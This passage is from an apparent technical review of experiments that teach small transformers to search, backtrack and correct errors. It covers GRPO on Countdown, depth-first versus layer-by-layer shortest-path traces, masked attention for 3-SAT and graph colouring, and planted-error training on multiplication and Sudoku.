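So far the search-trained models had only imitated a solver. Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward *r*. The advantage of an answer is

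*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, if two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The group's average replaces the extra copy of the model that APA needs to predict the reward. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

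The search-trained model improved at every budget. With 4,096 tokens it solved nearly 70% of the test problems, up from 51%, compared with 57% for the solver it had copied. Qin and colleagues reused only the training problems from the first stage. They conclude that the model discovered new and better search strategies, and they point out that the set of problems it solved within a given number of mistakes now overlapped less with the solver's.

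The rise in accuracy shows that the model had stopped copying the solver faithfully. The lower overlap is weaker evidence of this, because the index also falls when a model solves more problems. As with the gains from STaR and APA, part of this gain may come from pruning less than the solver does, rather than from choosing better branches. The size of the gain may also depend on the set-up, since GRPO helped the larger search-trained model of Pan and colleagues much less.

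GRPO changed the solution-only model in a different way. The model now solved about 41% of problems on a single attempt, more than any of the hand-written search strategies could solve with so little computation. But before GRPO, it could already solve all of these problems within 64 attempts. Its answers also became less varied, so drawing more of them helped much less than before. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports a similar pattern in pretrained models on school maths problems, where GRPO's clear lead on single attempts disappeared at 8 and 32 attempts.

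This loss of variety affects a search-trained model less because the model tries alternatives within a single trace. After a failed choice, the next one can depend on the failure recorded in the text. Separate answers are generated without seeing earlier failures, so a model that has come to assign high probability to a wrong answer will tend to repeat it.

### When nobody can check the answers

Best-of-n scoring assumes that something outside the model can pick out the correct answer. A short program can do this in Countdown and Sudoku, and a good set of tests may be enough in programming, but many other tasks have no reliable checker.

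The usual substitute is a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. Qin and colleagues found that voting with their solution-only Countdown model did about as well as a single attempt. Voting works best when different lines of reasoning lead to the same final answer. In Countdown the answer is the sequence of calculations itself, and a problem often has several correct ones, which split the vote.

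Without a checker, the solution-only model would therefore lose its lead in Countdown. Its single-attempt accuracy was below 41% before GRPO, and a vote adds almost nothing. The search-trained model solved 51% with one trace. It needs no outside checker because it compares each result with the target in its own text and stops when they match. Arithmetic errors can make that comparison wrong, but the 51% already excludes such cases.

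An imperfect checker can still make repeated guessing worthwhile if the number of attempts is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that if a checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, accuracy after *n* attempts is at most *nf* lower than with a perfect checker. If *f* is 1%, five attempts lose at most five percentage points. With many attempts, wrong answers that pass the check limit accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that accuracy levelled off at around 100 attempts, both for majority voting and for models trained to score answers.

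A better learned checker can recover many of the correct answers that majority voting misses. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), majority voting picked a wrong Countdown answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a learned checker. The checker helped most when correct answers were in the minority, because voting then usually picks a wrong one.

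## Depth-first and layer-by-layer traces for shortest paths

In *Dualformer*, Su and colleagues shortened traces by deleting parts of them. A more efficient algorithm can also produce shorter traces. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) compared an efficient shortest-path method with a depth-first search that has to redo some of its work. Transformers trained from scratch learned better from the depth-first traces, although these were about 75% longer.

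### One five-node graph, solved twice

The task is to find the cheapest route through a layered graph. Every edge leads from one layer to the next and has a whole-number cost. The start is alone in its layer, and so is the destination. The paper's example has five nodes:

```
n0 → n1  cost 2     n1 → n3  cost 3     n3 → n4  cost 1
n0 → n2  cost 1     n2 → n3  cost 2
```

Going through n1 costs 6 in total, and going through n2 costs 4. Each step of a trace gives a path from the start and its cost so far:

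```
    Layer by layer        Depth first
1   n0 n2         1       n0 n1         2
2   n0 n1         2       n0 n1 n3      5
3   n0 n1 n3      5       n0 n1 n3 n4   6
4   n0 n2 n3      3       n0 n2         1
5   n0 n2 n3 n4   4       n0 n2 n3      3
6                         n0 n2 n3 n4   4
```

The layer-by-layer method is a form of dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and stores the results for use in larger ones. It finds the shortest path to every node in one layer before moving to the next. It also lowers the distance to n3 from 5 to 3, but it does this before using the 5 to calculate any other distance, so each of the five edges needs only one step.

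The depth-first search has already used the distance of 5 to n3 to calculate a distance for n4. When it finds the shorter path to n3, it has to recalculate the distance for n4, which brings the total to six steps. If it had tried n2 first, it would have reached n3 at a distance of 3 straight away. The later path through n1 would not have improved on that, so the search would have stopped there after five steps.

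The 5 is the correct length of the path through n1, so replacing it with a better result isn't self-correction. The graphs also contain no dead ends, because every node leads to the destination.

Depth-first search can still avoid trying every route by extending a path only if it is the cheapest found so far to its last node. If there are *L* layers and no edge costs more than *C*, a node's best cost can fall at most about *CL* times. With up to *K* nodes per layer, the search therefore needs at most roughly *CL*²*K*² steps. The layer-by-layer method needs about *LK*², and the number of complete routes grows like *K*^*L*.

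### The parameter η

Alberghi and colleagues generated all their traces with one program. It keeps a list of edges that lead out of nodes it has already reached, and picks the next edge at random with a weight of

exp(−ηℓ)

where ℓ is the edge's layer, counted from 0 at the start. Whenever an edge gives a cheaper path to a node, the program puts that node's outgoing edges back on the list.

At η = +5, an edge is about 148 times as likely to come next as an edge one layer farther from the start, so the program almost always finishes a layer before going deeper. At η = −5, the preference reverses and the search is depth-first. At η = 0, all the listed edges are equally likely. Edges in the same layer come in random order at every setting.

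The traces average 33 steps at η = +5, 43 at η = 0 and 58 at η = −5. Depth-first lengths also vary more, with a standard deviation of 54 steps compared with 20, partly because a search that happens to try the shorter paths first has little to redo.

### Better results from longer traces

The graphs had up to seven layers after the start, up to six nodes in each inner layer, and edge costs from 1 to 5. The model had three transformer layers and 28.5 million parameters. Its design followed Phi-3, a family of small language models from Microsoft, but its initial weights were random. An answer counted as correct only if it gave a lowest-cost route and stated the cost correctly.

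With both 32 million and 128 million training tokens, the depth-first model was the most accurate on new graphs, followed by the layer-by-layer model and then the random-order model. The paper shows most of these accuracies only as curves, but it lists 82% for the random-order model when that model always chose the most likely token.

Depth-first traces were longer, so the depth-first model was trained on fewer graphs for the same number of tokens. Alberghi and colleagues put the difference at about a third, but the dataset sizes they mention, about 200,000 depth-first examples and 340,000 layer-by-layer ones, suggest it was closer to 40%. When they trained both models on about 200,000 graphs, the performance gap widened, and only the depth-first model worked reliably on new graphs. The equal-token result is fairer, because training on equal numbers of graphs gave the depth-first model more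 tokens.

A model trained on layer-by-layer traces from about 340,000 graphs did well even on seven-layer graphs, where a solution-only model trained on the same number failed. According to the paper's appendix, both the depth-first and the layer-by-layer models approach perfect accuracy with enough data, so the main advantage of depth-first traces is that the model needs fewer examples.

### Repeating steps of the efficient trace

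Longer traces give a model more tokens to compute over, which alone might explain the result. To test this, Alberghi and colleagues lengthened the layer-by-layer traces in two ways. In the systematic version, every step appears twice in a row. In the random version, the program discards half of its results after writing them down and must write those steps again later. Since it may discard a repeated step too, each step appears 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times on average. Both versions average 65 steps, more than the depth-first traces.

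| Training traces | Average steps | Accuracy on new graphs (128M tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 58 | highest |
| Layer-by-layer | 33 | second to depth-first |
| Layer-by-layer, every step doubled | 65 | slightly below plain layer-by-layer |
| Layer-by-layer, random repeats | 65 | 18% without randomness, 81% with it |

Neither kind of repetition helped, so length alone doesn't explain the advantage. The doubled traces did slightly worse than the originals, possibly because the model saw about half as many graphs.

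The 18% is a poor measure of how well the random-repeat model finds shortest paths. The text doesn't mark which results the program discarded, so the model has no basis for predicting whether it needs to repeat a step. When it always chose the most likely token, it often fell into loops and averaged 231 steps. At a sampling temperature of 1, where it chose tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it averaged 74 steps and found the shortest path for 81% of graphs.

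The random-order model had a milder form of the same problem. At temperature 0, its traces averaged 62 steps, compared with 43 in its training data. A temperature of 0.5 reduced the average to 53 and raised accuracy from 82% to 87%.

### Confidence as an explanation

Alberghi and colleagues argue that depth-first traces are easier to learn because each step usually builds on the one before it, which makes the next step easier to predict. As evidence, they measured next-token confidence, the average probability a model assigns to the tokens it generates. The depth-first model had the highest confidence and the random-order model had the lowest, the same order as their accuracies.

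A model's confidence depends on the traces as well as on how well it has learned them. The paper's appendix includes two correct model-written traces for the same ten-node graph, a depth-first trace with 24 steps and a layer-by-layer trace with 16. In the layer-by-layer trace, any unused edge in the current layer may come next, so there are up to six options. In the depth-first trace, only the current node's unused edges may come next, so there are at most three options, and in 15 of the 24 steps there is only one. Even a model that knew both algorithms perfectly would be less confident on the layer-by-layer trace, where it would give the actual next step an average probability of about 50%, compared with about 81% in the depth-first trace.

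The two traces also differ in how far back the model has to look for the path to extend. In the depth-first trace, 14 of the 24 steps add one node to the path in the line directly above. None of the 16 steps in the layer-by-layer trace do this, so the model has to find the right path in an earlier line each time. This could make learning harder even if the order of the steps were fixed.

Practice at writing complete routes might also matter, because the final answer is always a route from start to destination. The depth-first trace contains six such routes, and the layer-by-layer trace contains only two. Next-token confidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

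The doubled traces are evidence that making steps easier to predict isn't enough to improve accuracy. Every second step exactly copies the one before, so the average step is much easier to predict, but accuracy didn't improve. Predictable steps may help only if they also give the model practice at the calculations it needs.

A cleaner test would put the edges within each layer in a fixed order, so that neither kind of trace contained random choices. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which the model only had to list the nodes of a tree in depth-first or breadth-first order, both fully determined by the tree. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 50,000 traces for each order. This time the model learned breadth-first order sooner, and spent many more epochs (passes through the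 data) at low accuracy on depth-first order.

Phua and colleagues attribute the greater difficulty of learning depth-first traces to how the traces store information. To decide whether to return to a parent, a depth-first model must check that it has visited every child, and the record of those visits is scattered through the trace. When the trace listed the visited children at each return, depth-first order became as easy to learn as breadth-first. For a node with 64 children, the list lengthened the trace from 455 tokens to 7,402 but reduced the training needed to reach 99% accuracy from about 20 epochs to fewer than 10.

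Depth-first order is therefore not easier to learn in general. The shortest-path traces repeat the whole current path in every step, which keeps part of the relevant information nearby in the trace, while the plain tree traces list only nodes. The advantage Alberghi and colleagues found may depend on this notation, the random order within layers, or both.

### More layers and more data

A small transformer can probably represent the layer-by-layer algorithm, so the model's difficulty likely has another cause. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) proves that two transformer layers are enough for depth-first traversal and for Dijkstra's algorithm, a shortest-path method that never needs to reopen a finished node. The weights in these proofs are set by hand, so the proofs don't show that training would find them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026)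 prove that an idealised form of training on carefully chosen examples can teach a two-layer transformer depth-first search that works on new graphs. Their search looks for any route to the target and doesn't compare costs.

The depth-first lead held at both token budgets, one four times the size of the other, but it might narrow in larger models. With layer-by-layer traces, a six-layer model trained on 32 million tokens did about as well as the three-layer model trained on 128 million. The paper shows no matching six-layer result for depth-first traces.

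Slow training may also have contributed. The main experiments used a low, constant learning rate. When Alberghi and colleagues started with a rate 25 times higher and reduced it to zero, the layer-by-layer model reached a better peak, although results varied more between runs. They state that the depth-first model kept its advantage, but for this schedule they show curves only for layer-by-layer training.

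### When the model turns back

In the ten-node depth-first trace, the model turns back nine times. Part of the trace, with comments added, shows why:

```
15  n0 n3 n5 n7 n9   4    destination: turn back
16  n0 n3 n5 n8      4    cheaper than the earlier 5: go on
17  n0 n3 n5 n8 n9   6    destination: turn back
18  n0 n3 n4         2    cheaper than the earlier 3: go on
19  n0 n3 n4 n8      4    no cheaper than 4: turn back
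20  n0 n3 n4 n7      3    no cheaper than 3: turn back
```

When the model finds a shorter path, it continues and redoes the later steps. It turns back when it has finished with a branch. Six of the nine turns come right after it reaches the destination, where the search order alone determines the next move. The other three require comparing distances. Steps 16 and 19 both reach n8 at a distance of 4, but the model continues from the first and turns back from the second, so it can't be deciding by position alone.

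Changes during training also suggest that the model learns to use the costs. Depth-first models often improved suddenly near the start of their second pass through the data. The share of steps that built on the cheapest known paths rose from 50% to 98%, and the share whose cost matched the path rose from 33% to 97%. Before the jump, 20% of steps repeated earlier ones, and 40% of those repeats gave a different cost. This looks more like unreliable arithmetic than self-correction, because the repeats fell to 3% as the arithmetic improved.

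The 98% is an average over all steps, including many where the model has no costs to compare. A more direct test would change a single cost in the trace and let the model continue. If step 16 gave a cost of 6 instead of 4, the new path's cost would no longer be lower than the earlier 5, and a model that relies on the written costs should turn back instead of going on to n9. Alberghi and colleagues don't report such a test.

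## What triggers the decision to turn back in constraint puzzles

Phua and colleagues gave models trained from scratch pairs of search traces with the same current state but different histories. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, a standard transformer chose a different next move for 29% of the pairs. Changing one cost in a trace would instead test whether a model relies on the written state.

### Same state, same decision

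The right choice between continuing and turning back depends only on the current state of the search, because any continuation that solves the puzzle from that state works regardless of how the search got there. Phua and colleagues define the state as the values assigned so far, the values still open to each variable, and the alternatives already tried.

A 3-SAT puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause offers up to three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The paper's example has three variables:

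```
C1   v1 or v2 or v3
C2   not v1 or not v2
C3   not v1 or v2 or not v3
C4   v1 or not v2 or not v3
```

The solver works through it as follows:

```
set v1 = true     C2 forces v2 = false      continue
set v3 = true     C3 can no longer hold     turn back
set v3 = false    all four clauses hold     solved
```

The first line uses unit propagation. When only one condition in a clause can still hold, the solver sets that variable to make it hold. The second line exposes a contradiction, since every condition in C3 is now false. (Full unit propagation would have avoided this failed attempt. With v1 true and v2 false, C3 already forces v3 to be false.)

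A solver that set v2 to false and then v1 to true would reach the same state as after the first line. It should also continue, and it can succeed only if v3 is false.

Turning back at C3 is a reactive decision, because the contradiction has already appeared. A proactive decision would leave a dead end before any contradiction appears. Another formula in the paper's appendix shows how hard that can be. Setting its variable v0 to false leaves four clauses to satisfy:

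```
v1 or v2            not v1 or v2
v1 or not v2        not v1 or not v2
```

Each clause still has two open conditions, so propagation detects no conflict. But each of the four ways to set v1 and v2 breaks one clause, so the state is already a dead end. Detecting this requires looking ahead. Phua and colleagues concentrate on reactive decisions.

### Scattered retrieval

A model can base the decision to turn back on the state only if it can read that state from the trace. In the tree-listing task described earlier, the record of which children a depth-first model had visited was spread through the trace, a problem Phua and colleagues call scattered retrieval.

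Suppose the model has to recall *k* visited children and recalls each one correctly with probability *r*. If the errors are independent, it recalls all of them correctly with probability *r*^*k*. For *r* = 0.99, that probability is 92% with 8 children and 53% with 64.

Phua and colleagues tested this formula on trees with one root and between 4 and 128 children. They estimated *r* from the smallest trees, and the formula then predicted accuracy on larger trees well, except at 128 children. But with longer training, the model reached at least 99.9% accuracy at 64 children, which by the formula requires fewer than two recall errors in 100,000. At that size, scattered information slowed learning but didn't prevent it. Each model also trained on only one value of *k*, so it could have learned to stop at a fixed point in the trace without recalling any children.

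Phua and colleagues fixed the problem for every *k* by restating the relevant facts beside the decision, a method they call localization, but the full lists of visited children were long. At 64 children, a short scratchpad filled in by an outside program worked almost as well. It added about 65 tokens to the trace, and the model reached 99% accuracy in about nine passes through the data, less than half as many as with the plain trace.

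A transformer can also combine scattered records without such help. In the two-layer network that Ma and Sojoudi construct, one part of the second layer adds a score to each child of the current node and subtracts a score from each node already in the trace, so the two cancel out for visited children. Another part gives the current node's parent a smaller positive score. The parent therefore has the highest score only when no unvisited child remains, so the network turns back without a separate test for a dead end.

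### History entanglement

In the 3-SAT traces, each step begins by restating the unassigned variables and their current status. The model could decide whether to turn back from this text alone, but it can also use all the earlier steps. Next-token training rewards any pattern that predicts the solver's next move. If contradictions tend to come in clusters, for example, a model might learn to turn back after several recent contradictions instead of checking the current clauses. Phua and colleagues call this dependence on earlier steps "history entanglement".

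To expose the effect of search history on the model's next move, researchers paired histories from several randomised searches that had reached identical state text at the same search depth by different routes. They then compared the model's predictions after each history. The models had 6 million parameters and trained on 5,000 solver traces for each condition. In 3-SAT, the most likely next move was the same after both histories in 71.4% of 28,420 pairs. In graph colouring, where connected nodes must have different colours, it was the same in 89.1% of 458 pairs.

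These figures overstate how often the model disagreed about turning back, because the next move also includes the choice of which variable to set, and several choices may be equally good. Still, the model was clearly using more than the current state.

### A mask over earlier decisions

Phua and colleagues' remedy is Selective State Attention, a fixed rule about which tokens the model can attend to. They divide each trace into the problem statement and a series of blocks, one per decision. A token can attend to the problem statement and to earlier tokens in its own block, but not to earlier blocks. Position numbers restart in every block, so they don't indicate how long the search has run.

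With this mask, the prediction depends only on the problem and the current block, so the masked model had to choose the same move for both members of every pair, and it did. This confirms that the mask works as intended, but doesn't show that the model makes good decisions.

Phua and colleagues tested the models on new, solvable 3-SAT problems with 50 variables. In one format, the trace grew as the search went on. In the other, a program removed the history at each step and gave the model only the problem and the current state.

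| Model and training data | Solved, history kept | Solved, history removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 5,000 full traces | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Masked attention, 5,000 full traces | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary attention, 5,000 single states | – | 69.3% |
| Ordinary attention, 100,000 single states | – | 93.0% |
| Small non-transformer network, state features | – | 99.2% |

The contrast between 93.4% and 4.8% overstates the benefit of the mask. Removing the history puts the ordinary model in a situation it rarely met in training, whereas the masked model could never see the history. It is fairer to compare the models with the history kept, where the mask leads by 12 points. Even that lead is uncertain, because the ordinary model's results had a standard deviation of 11 points between training runs.

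Phua and colleagues attribute the masked model's low score with the history kept to token positions beyond the range seen in training. A simpler explanation is that the model ran out of tokens, since 70% of its runs hit the limit. In graph colouring, raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased the masked model's solve rate from 69.5% to 97%. The ordinary model stayed at 68.5%, so the token limit was not holding it back.

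The single-state results show that ordinary attention can learn to decide from the state. When trained on 100,000 separate states, the ordinary model did as well as the masked one. The mask's advantage is that the masked model reaches the same result when trained on full traces, which contain roughly 150,000 decisions.

### Turning back too often or too rarely

The masked model also did better on other puzzles. In Blocks World, in the table below, the task is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks into a given layout. The 75-variable 3-SAT problems have a clause-to-variable ratio at which random problems tend to be hardest.

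| Puzzle | Ordinary attention | Masked attention |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 30 nodes | 69.9% | 98.3% |
| Graph colouring, 50 nodes | 0.2% | 96.2% |
| Blocks World, 5 blocks | 8.7% | 50.7% |
| Blocks World, 7 blocks | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| 3-SAT, 75 variables | 6.4% | 11.4% |

The size of the advantage depends on the set-up. Another experiment in the paper gave solve rates of 34.3% and 51.3% for 30-node colouring. In a fourth task, parsing ambiguous expressions, the masked model succeeded every time with or without the history, while the ordinary model got much worse without it.

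The ordinary model turned back too rarely on one puzzle and too readily on another. In one Blocks World run it never turned back, while the masked model did so about 15 times per problem. In a run on 30-variable 3-SAT problems, the ordinary model falsely reported that no solution existed in 35.5% of its searches, while the masked model never did. A search can exhaust its options on a solvable problem only if it has wrongly abandoned a branch containing a solution.

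Phua and colleagues also tested the decision to turn back on its own. They used a program to choose the next variable, so the model only had to continue or turn back. In graph colouring, the masked model was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the ordinary model, which wrongly turned back in about a third of cases.

A separate test on 50-variable 3-SAT problems was less favourable to the mask. It used 1,314 states, 113 of which contained an exposed contradiction. Each model was scored on how well its probability of turning back separated those 113 from states that could still lead to a solution. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random state with a contradiction gets a higher probability than a random solvable one. The masked model scored 0.904, while the ordinary model scored 0.944 with its history and 0.772 without it.

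So the history helped the ordinary model here, and it performed slightly better than the masked one. The histories in this test came from a fixed set of searches. When the model runs its own search, its earlier decisions can produce histories unlike those in its training data, and the patterns it learned in training may then lead to wrong decisions. The masked model was also far from reliable, since it assigned turning back a probability of at most 50% in more than half of the states with a contradiction.

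Even with a perfect detector of dead ends, the ordinary model solved only 46.3% of the 3-SAT problems, while the masked model solved all of them. The ordinary model must therefore have chosen worse variables or values, in addition to making worse decisions about when to turn back.

### Other attempts to remove the dependence

Phua and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the influence of history without permanently blocking access to it. These are the results on the 50-variable problems:

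| Change | Solved, history kept | Solved, history removed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop earlier blocks at random, half the time | 24.8% | 3.8% |
| Keep only the last three blocks | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Blank out the history | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Use an LSTM, an older kind of network | 6.8% | 3.1% |

It is surprising that blanking failed, because it should leave the model with only the state to learn from. Training on single states worked much better, so the state's position in the sequence may matter, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

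Another attempt penalized the model during training for giving different predictions after different histories. The resulting model kept the penalty low by almost always continuing, so its decisions were consistent but it missed every contradiction.

The mask fails if the current block doesn't describe the state well. When the blocks listed the unassigned variables without their status, the masked model solved 4.7% of problems with the history kept, while the ordinary model solved 18.2%. The ordinary model could presumably recover some of the missing information from earlier blocks, which the mask hides.

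### The cost of a wrong decision

Turning back too early is usually worse than turning back too late. In these searches, the solver never revisits an abandoned branch, so abandoning the wrong one can remove the only route to a solution. Missing a dead end only wastes time, as long as the solver eventually reaches a contradiction and backtracks.

Phua and colleagues measured the difference by adding random errors to a perfect dead-end detector. When the detector missed half of all dead ends, the search still solved every problem. Wrongly rejecting solvable states did much more damage:

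| Solvable states wrongly rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 55.9% |
| 30% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

If a solution requires *M* decisions and the detector wrongly rejects a solvable state with probability α, that solution survives with probability (1 − α)^*M*. With 20 decisions and α = 10%, the probability is about 12%. The measured solve rate is much higher because many problems have more than one route to a solution.

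*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, 2025) reaches a compatible result for small transformers that check their own steps. It proves that checking improves their answers if checking errors are rare enough.

### Seeing a dead end before the contradiction

Recognizing dead ends early would save a great deal of search. In one 3-SAT experiment, a solver that turned back only after a contradiction appeared solved 50.8% of problems and backtracked 518 times for each one it solved. With a perfect detector that identified dead ends before then, it solved every problem and backtracked about twice per problem.

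Phua and colleagues trained a small network and a transformer to detect dead states, using examples labelled as solvable or dead. At the default settings, neither ever triggered a backtrack. When made more sensitive, they rejected branches that contained solutions, which lowered the solve rate. One likely cause is the distribution shift that Ross and colleagues described, since the solver's traces rarely include the states that the model's own search reaches near critical decisions.

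A conventional solver did much better, raising the masked model's solve rate from 31.1% to 79.1% by searching ahead through up to 50 contradictions at each decision. Most of the dead ends that mattered were therefore fairly easy to detect by searching, but the trained networks had not learned to recognise them.

### How much the outside program does

Even in the reactive experiments, the model performs only part of the search. An outside program does the propagation, detects contradictions, writes out the state and carries out the return to an earlier decision. Every model solved almost no puzzles without this program, which makes the puzzles so easy that even random choices solved every 50-variable problem.

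This makes it hard to tell how much the learned decision contributes. Phua and colleagues report that the masked model solved 32.2% of problems when only the outside program could trigger backtracking, and 93.4% when the model's own output did. A gain this large would be odd, because the model learned to turn back at the contradictions that the program already detects. The comparison probably mixes the two test formats, because 32.2% is close to the masked model's score with the history kept, while 93.4% is its score with the history removed.

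Other transformers carry out the whole process in the text they generate. The Sudoku model of Giannoulis and colleagues fills in forced cells, writes a dead-end token when a cell has no valid value, and then tries a different digit in the last cell it guessed. It solved nearly all its puzzles even though it uses ordinary attention over the full trace.

Access to the history doesn't always prevent good decisions about turning back. Giannoulis and colleagues used a model seven times as large and trained it on a constant supply of new puzzles. When several forced moves were possible, their training gave credit for all of them, not just the one the solver made next. That may have made the model less likely to learn accidental patterns in the solver's order, but the two groups' experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

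Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, show that a transformer can also do the propagation for 3-SAT. They constructed a seven-layer network that makes deductions from all clauses at once and writes out its guesses and backtracks. For any limit on the number of variables and clauses, a version of this network solves every problem within it, though it may need exponentially many steps. The models they trained on such traces handled new types of formula with a familiar number of variables, but struggled with numbers of variables they hadn't seen in training.

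### Depth-first steps on larger graphs

Larger graph search problems also remain difficult when a model writes out its search steps. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find the first step of a route without writing out the search. In a second task, they gave the model a graph and a partial depth-first trace and asked for the next node. A three-layer model could learn this task at every graph size they tried, whereas searching without a written trace requires more layers to look further ahead.

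Learning became harder as the graphs grew. For graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation to learn the task.

The model was also less accurate when it had to backtrack a long way. It was always right when it didn't have to backtrack, but its accuracy fell to 56% when it had to go back past two visited nodes and to 15% when it had to go back past 15. Saparov and colleagues then inserted blank tokens at random between the visited nodes during training, which varied the distances between them in the text. This raised accuracy on the longest backtracks to 87%, but did not make larger graphs easier to learn.

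## Planted errors and the model's own errors

Retry data raised accuracy on arithmetic word problems, where the planted errors resembled mistakes the models already made. Wu and colleagues found that training on planted errors mostly didn't teach models to correct their own. They fine-tuned models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that had been pretrained on human prose, unlike the models in the from-scratch experiments.

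### Planting errors in multiplication and Sudoku

Synthetic error injection comes from self-driving cars, where engineers shift the camera view during training and teach the model to steer the car back into its lane.

Wu and colleagues used small versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The other was 4×4 Sudoku, where each move had to fill a cell that had only one possible digit left. For each task they trained one version of each model on correct solutions only, and another on a mixture in which 80% of solutions were correct and 20% had one to four errors planted at random steps. In condensed form, a planted error in 1234 × 5678 looks like this:

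```
9872 + 86380 = 106252      planted error (a wrong carry)
"I made a mistake"         recognition
9872 + 86380 = 96252       correction
```

They masked the wrong line but not the recognition or the correction.

The planted errors were chosen based on a study of the mistakes that fine-tuned models made. In multiplication, half of the errors planted in additions were wrong carries, and most of the rest changed one or two digits. In Sudoku, half were invalid moves and half filled a cell that still had other possible digits.

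They also checked how well the planted errors covered the models' own errors in multiplication. For each of 100 solutions containing an error, their program generated 10,000 planted errors for the incorrect step. The model's exact wrong line appeared at least once for 95.3% of Qwen's errors, 96.0% of Llama's and 99.0% of Gemma's. This test is fairly easy to pass, because even an error that the program generates with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing. But for 70% of Qwen's errors, the program produced the exact line more than 15% of the time.

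### Recognition and correction

To test the models, Wu and colleagues cut off a solution just after its first error and let the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next line flagged a mistake, and as corrected if the line after that was right. The "own" errors came from the version trained only on correct solutions, so strictly speaking they were a near-identical model's errors.

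In Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of its own. In multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of its own. Qwen still recognised 78% of its own multiplication errors, compared with 100% of planted ones, but its correction rate fell from 99% for planted errors to 40% for its own. Adding randomness to the output made little difference to correction, and giving the correction lines more weight in training didn't help either.

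Qwen's multiplication results don't fit Wu and colleagues' statement that models which recognise an error but don't correct it almost always repeat it. Out of 100 of its own errors, Qwen missed 22, corrected 40, and recognised but failed to correct 38. It repeated 25% of the 60 errors it didn't correct, which is 15, so it repeated at most 15 of the 38 it had recognised. That is still a lot, given how many other wrong numbers it could have written.

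The model probably corrects fewer of its own errors than planted ones partly because its own errors occur at harder steps. Planted errors fall at random steps, most of which the model can calculate correctly, so to correct them it only has to do what it would have done anyway. Its own errors fall at steps that a near-identical model has just got wrong, and correcting them requires the same calculation. A model could therefore notice both kinds of error equally well and still correct fewer of its own.

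The fall in Sudoku recognition is harder to explain this way. Wu and colleagues added Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, whereas checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. However, some errors in their Sudoku task are legal moves made too early. Checking for clashes is not enough to recognise these errors, because the model has to detect that the cell had another possible digit.

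*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that pretrained models often miss errors in their own output that they can correct when the same errors come from an outside source. This tendency can't explain the gap between planted errors and the model's own errors, though, because both kinds appeared in what the model treated as its own partial solution.

Training on planted errors raised accuracy by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it added roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma. Even if Qwen had previously failed every puzzle because of a single error, immediately correcting 8% of those errors would add only 8 points. Some of Qwen's gain must therefore have come from making fewer errors or from correcting them later in the solution.

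A small pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) also suggests that learning to predict corrections doesn't ensure that a model will make them. Pretrained models trained on verified corrections got better at predicting new ones, but when they continued from a solution containing an error, they reached the right answer less often than models trained by the standard method. The evidence is weak, because the original models already solved 86% to 92% of the problems and a single problem changed the score by 4 to 5 percentage points.

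### Why retry data did better

Ye and colleagues' retry data worked much better. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this, but masking is not one of them, because it barely affected accuracy on the word problems.

The frequency of planted errors probably isn't the cause either. Wu and colleagues planted an average of 0.5 errors per solution, and a four-digit multiplication takes about seven steps, so the rate was about 0.07 errors per step. That is between the retry rates of 0.05 and 0.1 in the word problems, where both rates raised accuracy on the longest problems by 0.5 to 13 points.

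The amount of training differs far more. Wu and colleagues' settings allow at most 41 million tokens, about a thousandth of the 39 billion that Ye and colleagues used for medium problems. Wu and colleagues estimate that each model saw about 100,000 wrong steps, but their settings imply about 20,000 unless they packed several solutions into each training sequence. Ye and colleagues doubled the retry data in one experiment but didn't test how little would be enough, so the effect of the difference in training is unknown.

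Pretrained models can still benefit from retry data. Raczkowska and colleagues gained 4 points by training all the weights of a pretrained coding model on it. They suggest their small dataset may explain why they gained less than Ye and colleagues did. But they didn't measure how often their model corrected its own errors, so its gain, like Qwen's in Sudoku, may have come partly from making fewer errors.

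The kind of error may matter most. In the word problems, the error is choosing a quantity too early, and the cancelled line signals that the model should choose another. Often more than one alternative is right. Multiplication has only one right result, and ruling out 106,252 doesn't reveal it. The Sudoku errors fall in between, since filling a cell too early resembles calculating a quantity too early. This explanation fits the larger gains in Sudoku but not Gemma's lack of any gain.

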